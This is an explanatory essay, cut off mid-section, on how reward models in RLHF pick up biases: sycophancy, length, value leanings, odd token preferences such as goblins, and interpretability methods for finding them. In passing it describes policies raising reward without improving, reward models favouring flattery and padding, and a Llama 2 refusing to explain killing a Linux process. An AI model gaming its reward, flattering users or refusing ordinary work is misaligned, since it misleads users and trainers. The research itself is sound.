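This is a theoretical model of how people judge, but it describes a practical worry well. A reward model treats an even split between two answers the same way whether they are equally good or one contains a serious error that nobody noticed.

Researchers have studied sycophancy, a leaning towards answers that agree with the user, more than most other leanings. In the standard early paper on it, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf for 23 features, then used a regression to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than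 about six percentage points.

They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the model favours agreement, because the corrections were unexplained and the persuasive answers had been chosen by another reward model as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

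*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, with no complete account of how comparisons produce a biased reward and then a sycophantic policy. In a follow-up from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false or doubtful ones, using an AI grader that matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with judges from five countries. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which complicates the idea that people simply like flattery.

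The datasets differed sharply in some cases that called for correction. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. So the taste for flattery that a reward model inherits from people can vary, and it depends a good deal on who the judges are and what developers ask of them.

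But judges who agree only with true claims can still produce a sycophantic reward model. If most claims in the data are true, "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right" rank most pairs the same way. This is the same problem as with length, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility themselves.

### What the starting model contributes

Where human comparisons don't settle which values a reward model favors, other factors do. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the language model developers build a reward model from affects which values score highly.

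The researchers took ten leading reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Six were built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 prompts, half of them variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. Each model scored 263 words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

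For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect what the words mean. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

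The results were less clear for a second list, of 2,040 words about moral values. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference was in the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing. That looks more like a general tendency to give those words high scores than like a value.

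The gap between these models may not come from their different developers and training data, because an earlier study found a similar gap between two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons. When that study scored every token in the vocabulary, "Love" came top for the Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the underlying language models before any reward training. They computed how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to answer with each word, and found the same split both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the raw versions that had only learned to predict text.

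They also ran the formula for the ideal policy backwards, to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

In practice, they weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that words that were unlikely under both models didn't dominate the ranking. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

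Finally, they trained reward models from the two small base models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data shrank the gap, but offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma-based ones, and still differed from the others at the largest amount of data. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings too.

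Preference data probably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the starting model may matter most on questions like this. In their own training runs, the researchers also used small models and trained only a limited set of added weights. Retraining every weight might have removed more of the difference. Still, two reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about love and freedom, so an observer can't predict from the comparisons alone whether a given model will score love or freedom higher.

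### What a complete record of the data would tell an observer

Suppose a developer published each prompt, both answers, the judge's choice, who the judge was and what instructions they had. An observer could count how often the longer answer won and find the pairs in which the shorter answer was more correct. They could separate helpfulness judgements from harmlessness judgements, see which judges disagreed, and list the subjects that no comparison covered. They could also predict fairly well which of two ordinary answers the reward model would score higher.

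People who used the record of human comparisons to predict the reward model's scores could only guess at the reasons for those scores. They might see that preferred answers tended to be longer, to be correct and to agree with the user, but not how much weight the model had given to each trait. The record would be least useful for unfamiliar answers, where the scores depend heavily on the starting model and the details of training. These answers may well include the highest-scoring ones.

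If the developer also published the starting weights and the training code, the observer could repeat the training and get much the same reward model, but they still couldn't interpret the network. To find out whether it rewards length or correctness, they would do better to compare its scores for a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

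## What can be learned by testing a reward model on examples?

If a reward model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, an experimenter can remove sentences from the long answer one at a time and see how the score changes. This would be hard to do with a human judge, who gets tired, remembers the earlier versions and may choose differently the next day. A reward model's score depends only on the text, so the experimenter can change a single word and attribute any change in the score to that word.

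Scoring a short answer also takes only a fraction of a second, and anyone who has the weights can do it as often as they like.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion weights, and nine of them were in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads text, and they include words, word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Llama-based models have about 128,000 of them and Gemma-based models about 256,000.

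In this study, one developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "Love", and its Llama-based model gave its highest to "Freedom". The two models differed even more in their lowest scores. The Gemma-based model gave these to words for violence, "Hitler", slurs and profanities, while the Llama-based model gave most of them to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". The researchers suggest that the Gemma-based model was influenced more by training for harmlessness and the Llama-based model more by training for helpfulness. This is plausible, but the developers documented their training too poorly for anyone to confirm it.

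All ten token rankings were positively correlated, but some pairs of models were much closer than others. Models near each other on the leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly, and sharing a base model made their rankings slightly more similar. Leaderboard position therefore reflects something about what the models score highly, but a developer who replaced one top-twenty model with another would still be changing the objective.

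The wording of the question also affected the scores in ways that a simple scale from bad to good wouldn't predict. Christian and colleagues repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and used two published lists that rate words as positive or negative. With "best", nine of the ten models' scores separated mildly from strongly positive words more sharply than mildly from strongly negative ones. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but in only five models individually. The two rankings also weren't exact opposites, because many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

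Because of this, Christian and colleagues worry that developers' practice of asking judges which answer is better, not which is worse, may produce reward models that make fine distinctions among good answers but coarse ones among harmful answers. They did not test whether changing the question would help.

More common words also tended to score higher, partly because positive words are common in English. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. The policy's starting model already favours common words, and the KL penalty reinforces this by keeping the policy close to that model. If the reward also favours them, that may help explain why chatbots' answers often sound generic, although Christian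 and colleagues offer this only as a possibility.

The most troubling results concerned words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma-based one. Nearly all of the Llama-based model's 128,000 or so other tokens scored higher than "homosexuals", though most of them are also odd answers to the question. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. A low score is desirable when the question asks for the worst thing, but the two results together suggest that the model penalizes the word whatever the question. The researchers' explanation is that such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety training data, so the model learns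 to penalize the words along with the abuse.

### Comparing the scores with people's rankings

A list of high-scoring words doesn't show whether people would agree with it. Christian and colleagues compared the models with EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which they "rank higher". By January 2025, some 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. The researchers had each reward model score the same items as answers to a similar question, then measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

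$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ordered the same way} - \text{pairs ordered oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average was 0.29 between a model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the users ordered about 65 per cent of pairs the same way, and two models did so for about 78 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent.

The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, for another. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the users and around 6,600th for the models. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for the users and about 5,900th for the models.

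Not all of these gaps are errors in the models. The site's users are volunteers who probably aren't typical of other people, they see pictures, and someone who ranks gravity seventh out of everything may be judging importance more than goodness. A chatbot developer might also want sexual topics to score low as an answer to an innocent question. The disagreements among the models are harder to explain away, because the models all scored the same items with the same prompt and had much the same purpose.

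### From scores to reasons

A table of scores shows which answers score high but not why. One way to investigate why is to label many answers for features a person might care about, then calculate how much each feature adds to the score.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with the 160,800 pairs of hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, marked every answer for 19 features, of which two (helpfulness and harmlessness) were qualities the dataset was meant to teach and 17 were others, such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted a regression:

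$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau \, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, $\alpha_i$ accounts for the effect of the prompt, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the difference in score associated with the feature when the other labelled features stay the same. Revel and colleagues applied a regression to the reward model's scores, whereas Sharma and colleagues had used one to study people's choices in the same dataset.

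One test compared two versions of a small reward model with 435 million weights, from before and after its developers trained it on hh-rlhf. Before the training, harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points, and afterward it raised the score by 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8 to 6. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So training moved the scores in the intended direction, but the model still rewarded eloquence.

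The later model still disagreed with the human judges on 26 per cent of the pairs, even though its developers had trained it on this dataset. On 8 per cent of the pairs, the earlier model agreed with the judges and the later one did not. Some of the disagreement seems to come from flaws in the data. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the judges' choices 86 per cent of the time where both versions agreed with the judges, but only 34 per cent of the time where both disagreed with them. Careless or ambiguous human choices would produce this pattern, although two independently trained systems can also share a mistake.

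A regression like this can only find features that someone listed in advance. It also can't show that a feature causes the score. Harmless answers may tend to share a phrase that isn't among the 19 features, and if the model rewards that phrase, the regression will attribute the effect to harmlessness. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the feature being tested and score the answer again.

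*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such edits. It starts with two answers to a prompt, with the higher-scoring one marked. A language model, the explainer, proposes in plain English what the reward model may be responding to, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". A second language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes in both directions if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers collected passing and failing explanations and trained the explainer to produce more passing ones.

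They tested it on three reward models, with 300 new pairs and three explanations per pair. The best explainer's explanations passed in both directions 48.4 per cent of the time. The special training clearly helped, since GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, passed 35.6 per cent of the time on the same reward model without it. An older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 21.1 per cent of the time. If the edits moved scores up and down at random, a worthless explanation could pass both tests a quarter of the time.

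The same explanations did far better at an easier task, which was to identify the answer the reward model had preferred. He and colleagues found that they did so 91.6 per cent of the time. This overstates how well anyone could predict the scores in advance, because the explainer wrote the explanations knowing which answer had won. But the gap between the two figures here measures the difference between predicting a comparison and explaining it. An explanation can identify the winner by describing a feature that tends to accompany winning, even if adding that feature to the other answer would not raise its score.

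The researchers examined only 50 pairs scored by one of the three reward models and found six habits that might raise an answer's score without improving it. The model seemed to reward padding, more formal wording, repeating the user's details back to them, mentioning adjacent topics, sounding decisive, and giving numerical confidence ranges. They illustrate formal wording by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". But a broader summary of the same model's preferences also included plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. A model can reward padding on some prompts and brevity on others, so explanations that hold for particular pairs don't give a rule for predicting which answer it will prefer in the next pair.

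The findings still helped repair the model. He and colleagues added the six habits to rejected answers and trained the model to keep preferring the better answer. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from having more data.

### What benchmark accuracy measures

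Developers usually use a benchmark to compare reward models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose preferred answers were chosen in advance. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one, and each of its prompts has a preferred and a rejected answer. Its introduction presents evaluation as a way to learn which values these "opaque technologies" contain, but the result for each model is a percentage that measures how often it scored the preferred answer higher.

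*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. These prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth group contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it puts every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best averaged 84.1 per cent, with 98.4 on staying on topic but 66.3 on exact instructions.

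These numbers measure how reliable a reward model is on questions with a defensible answer. They measure its judgement on matters of taste much less well, though reward models are now used for much of that kind of judgement. The benchmark also has no question about whether "love" should beat "freedom", so a model could score 84 per cent with either preference.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) warned that a reward model's benchmark accuracy might not predict how good the final chatbot will be, a problem it called objective mismatch. The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and then uses those predictions to plan. A more accurate predictor can lead to worse plans, because its developers trained it for accuracy and not for planning. In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to agree with judges, train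 the policy to raise the reward model's score, and evaluate the finished chatbot with a separate set of tests. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, and Lambert now calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The paper's example is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program. Held-out accuracy at the time was typically 60 to 75 per cent, but such a figure doesn't show whether the errors include refusals like this one.

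*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence for the worry. It reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found more mixed results with their new version of the benchmark, which depended on how the developer used the scores.

Benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select an answer. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. For training a policy, they had the resources to try only 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks, and a comparable model trained with Direct Preference Optimization reached 60.3.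 Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that did about as well as the comparable model, so a higher benchmark score made almost no difference over this range. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, because they were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

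### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches badly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain part of this mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model could give gibberish a score of −5 and every sensible answer a score between 1.99 and 2.00, with better answers always scoring slightly higher. Its accuracy would be 100 per cent, and best-of-n sampling would always pick the best of the sampled answers, since only the order matters. But a policy that already writes sensible answers would learn very slowly from this model, because its good answers would score barely higher than its mediocre ones.

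The quantity that matters here is the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result applies to both the score used in training and the gold reward (the trusted scorer used as a stand-in for what people want). The variance depends on both the policy's answers and their scores, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy but poorly for training another.

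They checked this with a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using a strong existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They also made a distorted copy of the gold reward that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores. All of these reward models had the same overall scale.

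| Scorer | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with squeezed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed copy raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Early in training, training on a learned proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself did. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A measure that combined accuracy and variance had a correlation of 0.94.

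The negative figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned proxies and sometimes fell. But the table does show how a benchmark can mislead. A test made of UltraFeedback answers would rank the second scorer above the first, although the second is worse at ordering the answers it would judge in training. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with reward models of this profile learned poorly and tended to raise their scores without improving.

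So a reward model's benchmark score is weak evidence of how a policy trained on it will behave. The score is better evidence about a system that uses the reward model to pick from a list of responses, provided the list resembles the benchmark.

### The goblins

A reward model can also have a preference too odd for anyone to have put it in a benchmark. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its chatbots began comparing things to goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not pursue it for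 some months.

With GPT-5.4, launched by March 2026, the creatures became common enough for users and staff to notice, and OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was called Nerdy. It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. It made about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

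OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. Nobody had asked for mentions of goblins, although the instructions for the personality did call for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness.

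This comparison has a weakness, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing the goblin in the same answers with something ordinary and rescoring them would have shown how much the goblin itself affected the score. Still, the comparison and the concentration in Nerdy responses are together good evidence that the reward was responsible.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but the habit spread further. As mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in training with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also describes a loop that could reinforce the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training, so a word that the reward has made more common gets into the examples and becomes more common still. A search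 of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex.

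The account refers to a "reward signal" but doesn't specify what produced it. The signal may have come from a reward model trained on comparisons, or from a language model grading answers against a description of the personality. In either case, OpenAI had the scorer and could have run the comparison in November or any earlier month. It had no reason to ask about goblins until the chatbot's behaviour after release gave it one.

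### How much testing can cover

Goblins raise the question of how many other preferences are waiting for someone to suspect them. Systematic testing can't rule them out by brute force. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 128,000 one-token answers, which Christian and colleagues could score in full, but already gives about 16 billion answers of two tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph, the number is

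$$128{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{511}$$

A machine that had scored a trillion answers every second since the Big Bang would have reached about $10^{30}$.

Nearly all of those answers are gibberish, and testers can learn something general without scoring every one. If a reward model favours length, a few hundred pairs of long and short answers will show it. Testing works well for any preference that is both common and suspected. For example, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had the familiar biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

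Rare preferences are harder to find by testing examples. If an observer checks the scores of a million random answers from a chatbot and finds nothing strange, they can be 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that fewer than about three answers in a million get a strange score. Answers that rare can still determine the output of a system that generates a million answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

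Instead of drawing answers at random, a program can search for high scores directly. Because a reward model is a differentiable function, the program can calculate which changes of token are likely to raise the score, try them, keep the best and repeat. Christian and colleagues used this method on the small Gemma-based model and found that adding asterisks could raise a word's score, an effect that the complete list of one-token answers had not shown. "LOVE" scored 4.6 by itself and 9.0 with a pair of asterisks on either side, the markup that chatbots use for bold type. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that judges would prefer the version with asterisks about 99 times in 100.

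Searches of this kind improve on testing one guess at a time because they need no prior suspicion. But they change only a few tokens at each step and stop when they find no further improvement, so they can miss better answers elsewhere. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, a search that started from a row of x's ended with a garbled tribute to authentic love, which scored 9.7. Another started from a sentence saying that the matter is subjective and ended with a garbled version of the same claim, which scored 9.3. Neither run rules out an answer that scores 12. RewardExplainer has a related limit. It looks for reasons in pairs of existing answers, so it won't propose mentions of goblins as a reason if neither answer contains one.

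Finding a high-scoring response also doesn't explain why it scores well. When one search looked for an answer to a question about the worst thing ever, it produced "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!", which scored 7.5. The model may be responding to the claimed doctorate, the refusal to commit, the asterisks or the boast at the end. To find out, someone would have to remove these one at a time and score what was left.

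## Can a reward model's workings be read, or can it be built to be readable?

Anyone with a reward model's weights can record every number the network computes between receiving a text and scoring it, as well as test the model on examples. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have mostly built their tools for chatbots, but a reward model should be easier to study in some respects.

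### Adding up the score along one direction

A typical language model has a few dozen layers, each with two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part processes the result. Each part adds its output to a running vector, and at the end of the text the reward model multiplies this vector by a fixed vector of weights. Apart from a rescaling step near the end, the score is therefore a sum over the parts:

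$$r = w \cdot h + b = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right) + b$$

Here $h$ is the final vector, $w$ the reward weights, $b$ a constant and $e$ the vector that enters the first layer. The attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ add $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$. In a model with 32 layers, an observer can credit each of the 64 parts with its share of the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library built around this sum. The sum has to explain only one number for a reward model, while for a chatbot it would have to explain a separate number for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

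Nadaf tried the library on two open reward models built on Llama, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about 90 per cent of the way through the layers. In both models, the last feed-forward part was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96 per cent of pairs. These results might suggest that the models form their preferences in the last few layers.

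### Contributions and causes

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a part can contribute a lot to the sum without being responsible for the result. Suppose a reward model has three parts. The first detects that an answer is polite and signals this to the other two, but adds nothing to the score directly. The second adds 5 when it receives the signal. The third is a backup that adds 5 when it receives the signal, but only if the second has added nothing.

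Each part's share of the sum, called its attribution, is 5 for the second part and 0 for the others. But disabling the second part doesn't change the score, because the backup takes over. Disabling the first part lowers the score by 5.

Nadaf compared the two measures using activation patching. As the model scores the preferred answer, the program replaces one part's output with that part's output for the rejected answer and records how much the score changes. Testing all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair of answers, and Nadaf tested one pair in each of three categories on each model. If the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest effects, the correlation between the two rankings would be near 1. It averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

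On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward parts contributed the most, led by the final one at 5.60 points. Patching these parts had almost no effect, whereas patching the first two feed-forward parts had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points.

Nadaf's explanation is that other parts make up for a missing late one, as in the example. This can't be the full explanation, because no part comes after the last one to make up for it. Perhaps the last part adds much the same amount to both answers, so swapping its outputs changes little. The early layers' effects are also hard to interpret. A change of 30 points is nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in that category, and putting one text's early outputs into the processing of another text may simply garble it.

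Nadaf acknowledges that six pairs are very few, but they are enough to show that an exact sum can point to the wrong parts. Even a reliable version of this method would only identify a layer, and explaining a score in human terms also requires knowing what that layer responds to.

### Looking for features

The running vector in a model of this size has about 4,000 entries, and researchers generally find that a single entry responds to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It learns a long list of directions, often tens of thousands, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

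$$h \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, or feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given text. Training pushes the sum to match the original vector closely, and researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing. They guess what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) made an early attempt to interpret a reward model with sparse autoencoders in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. The model was open, had about 7 billion weights, and had learned from Anthropic's hh-rlhf comparisons. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers and found 32,000 features in each. They used a quick approximation to shortlist the 300 features most likely to affect the score, then removed these one at a time and rescored the text.

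Some of the findings were easy to understand and rather alarming. One feature was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, the reward model scored that reply lower than an irrelevant statement about Paris. The model also penalised web addresses and gave higher scores to answers that added "Thank you. No problem!" or that told the user "You're right" and apologised for being wrong.

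These explanations held up when the researchers changed the relevant features, but they were incomplete. Removing three features for conceding to the user lowered the score but didn't fully cancel the bonus, and removing the five strongest web-address features didn't fully cancel that penalty. The autoencoders for later layers, where the score takes its final form, were generally harder to interpret. Riggs and Brinkmann also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000.

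A commenter asked whether an autoencoder was needed, since people could notice that many high-scoring answers contain "thank you" and add the phrase to other answers to see how the scores change. Another commenter counted strings in the training data and found "https://" only in the rejected answer of 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer of 199, which is probably where the penalty came from. Riggs replied that features help people form hypotheses and catch side effects of their edits, such as losing the final full stop when they shorten an answer. That seems right, but the study didn't compare the two approaches. The model was also weak by the standards of the time, so stronger models may not score answers as crudely.

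Later work has tied features more closely to training. *SAFER* (2025) used an autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model and tested them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data.

### Removing a bias with a linear edit

An engineer who already suspects a particular bias can look for its direction without an autoencoder. Fein and colleagues did this for five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To find a direction for length, they took correct answers to maths questions in short and long versions, averaged the model's final vectors for each version, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction $p$. They then removed whatever part of each answer's vector lay along it:

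$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The last step multiplies $h$ by $w$, so this edit has the same effect as removing $p$ from the reward weights. It is therefore a small correction to the one step of the model that people can read easily.

The edit at least partly reduced three of the measured biases. The first was length. The oldest of the five models preferred long answers, as expected, but several newer ones had the opposite bias. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length, and the models now sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The edit narrowed the gap in both cases.

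The edit also reduced the models' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. Afterwards, the models were more likely to score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. The third bias concerned answer order. Accuracy varied by 2 to 28 per cent depending on the correct answer's position in a list, and the edit significantly reduced this variation in three models.

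Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly with all the edits combined, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. In a best-of-64 test on maths questions, the length edit almost eliminated the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a model got right by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Editing the models to reduce agreement couldn't fix this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. If agreement and correctness usually go together in the preference data, a reward model may well represent them along overlapping directions, in which case removing a single direction won't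 separate them.

Model style was the other bias they classed as resistant. Each reward model gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but were between 0.2 and 0.4 for some of those language models.

Even a bias that can be removed may be entangled with something useful. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and measured how strongly the model's preference for high confidence correlated with having the answer right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. A gentler edit avoided this damage. Nadaf's results give another reason to be careful with labelled directions. In Skywork-Reward, the directions for confidence and for hedging both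 pointed towards higher scores, although the two traits are close to opposites. Both directions may reflect something else that the example texts had in common.

### Scores made of named parts

Some developers try to avoid this detective work by building the score out of named parts. ArmoRM, the second model in Nadaf's tests, is a well-known example from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It gives each answer 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which it learned from datasets where judges had rated answers on each attribute. A second, small network looks at the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

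$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x, y)$$

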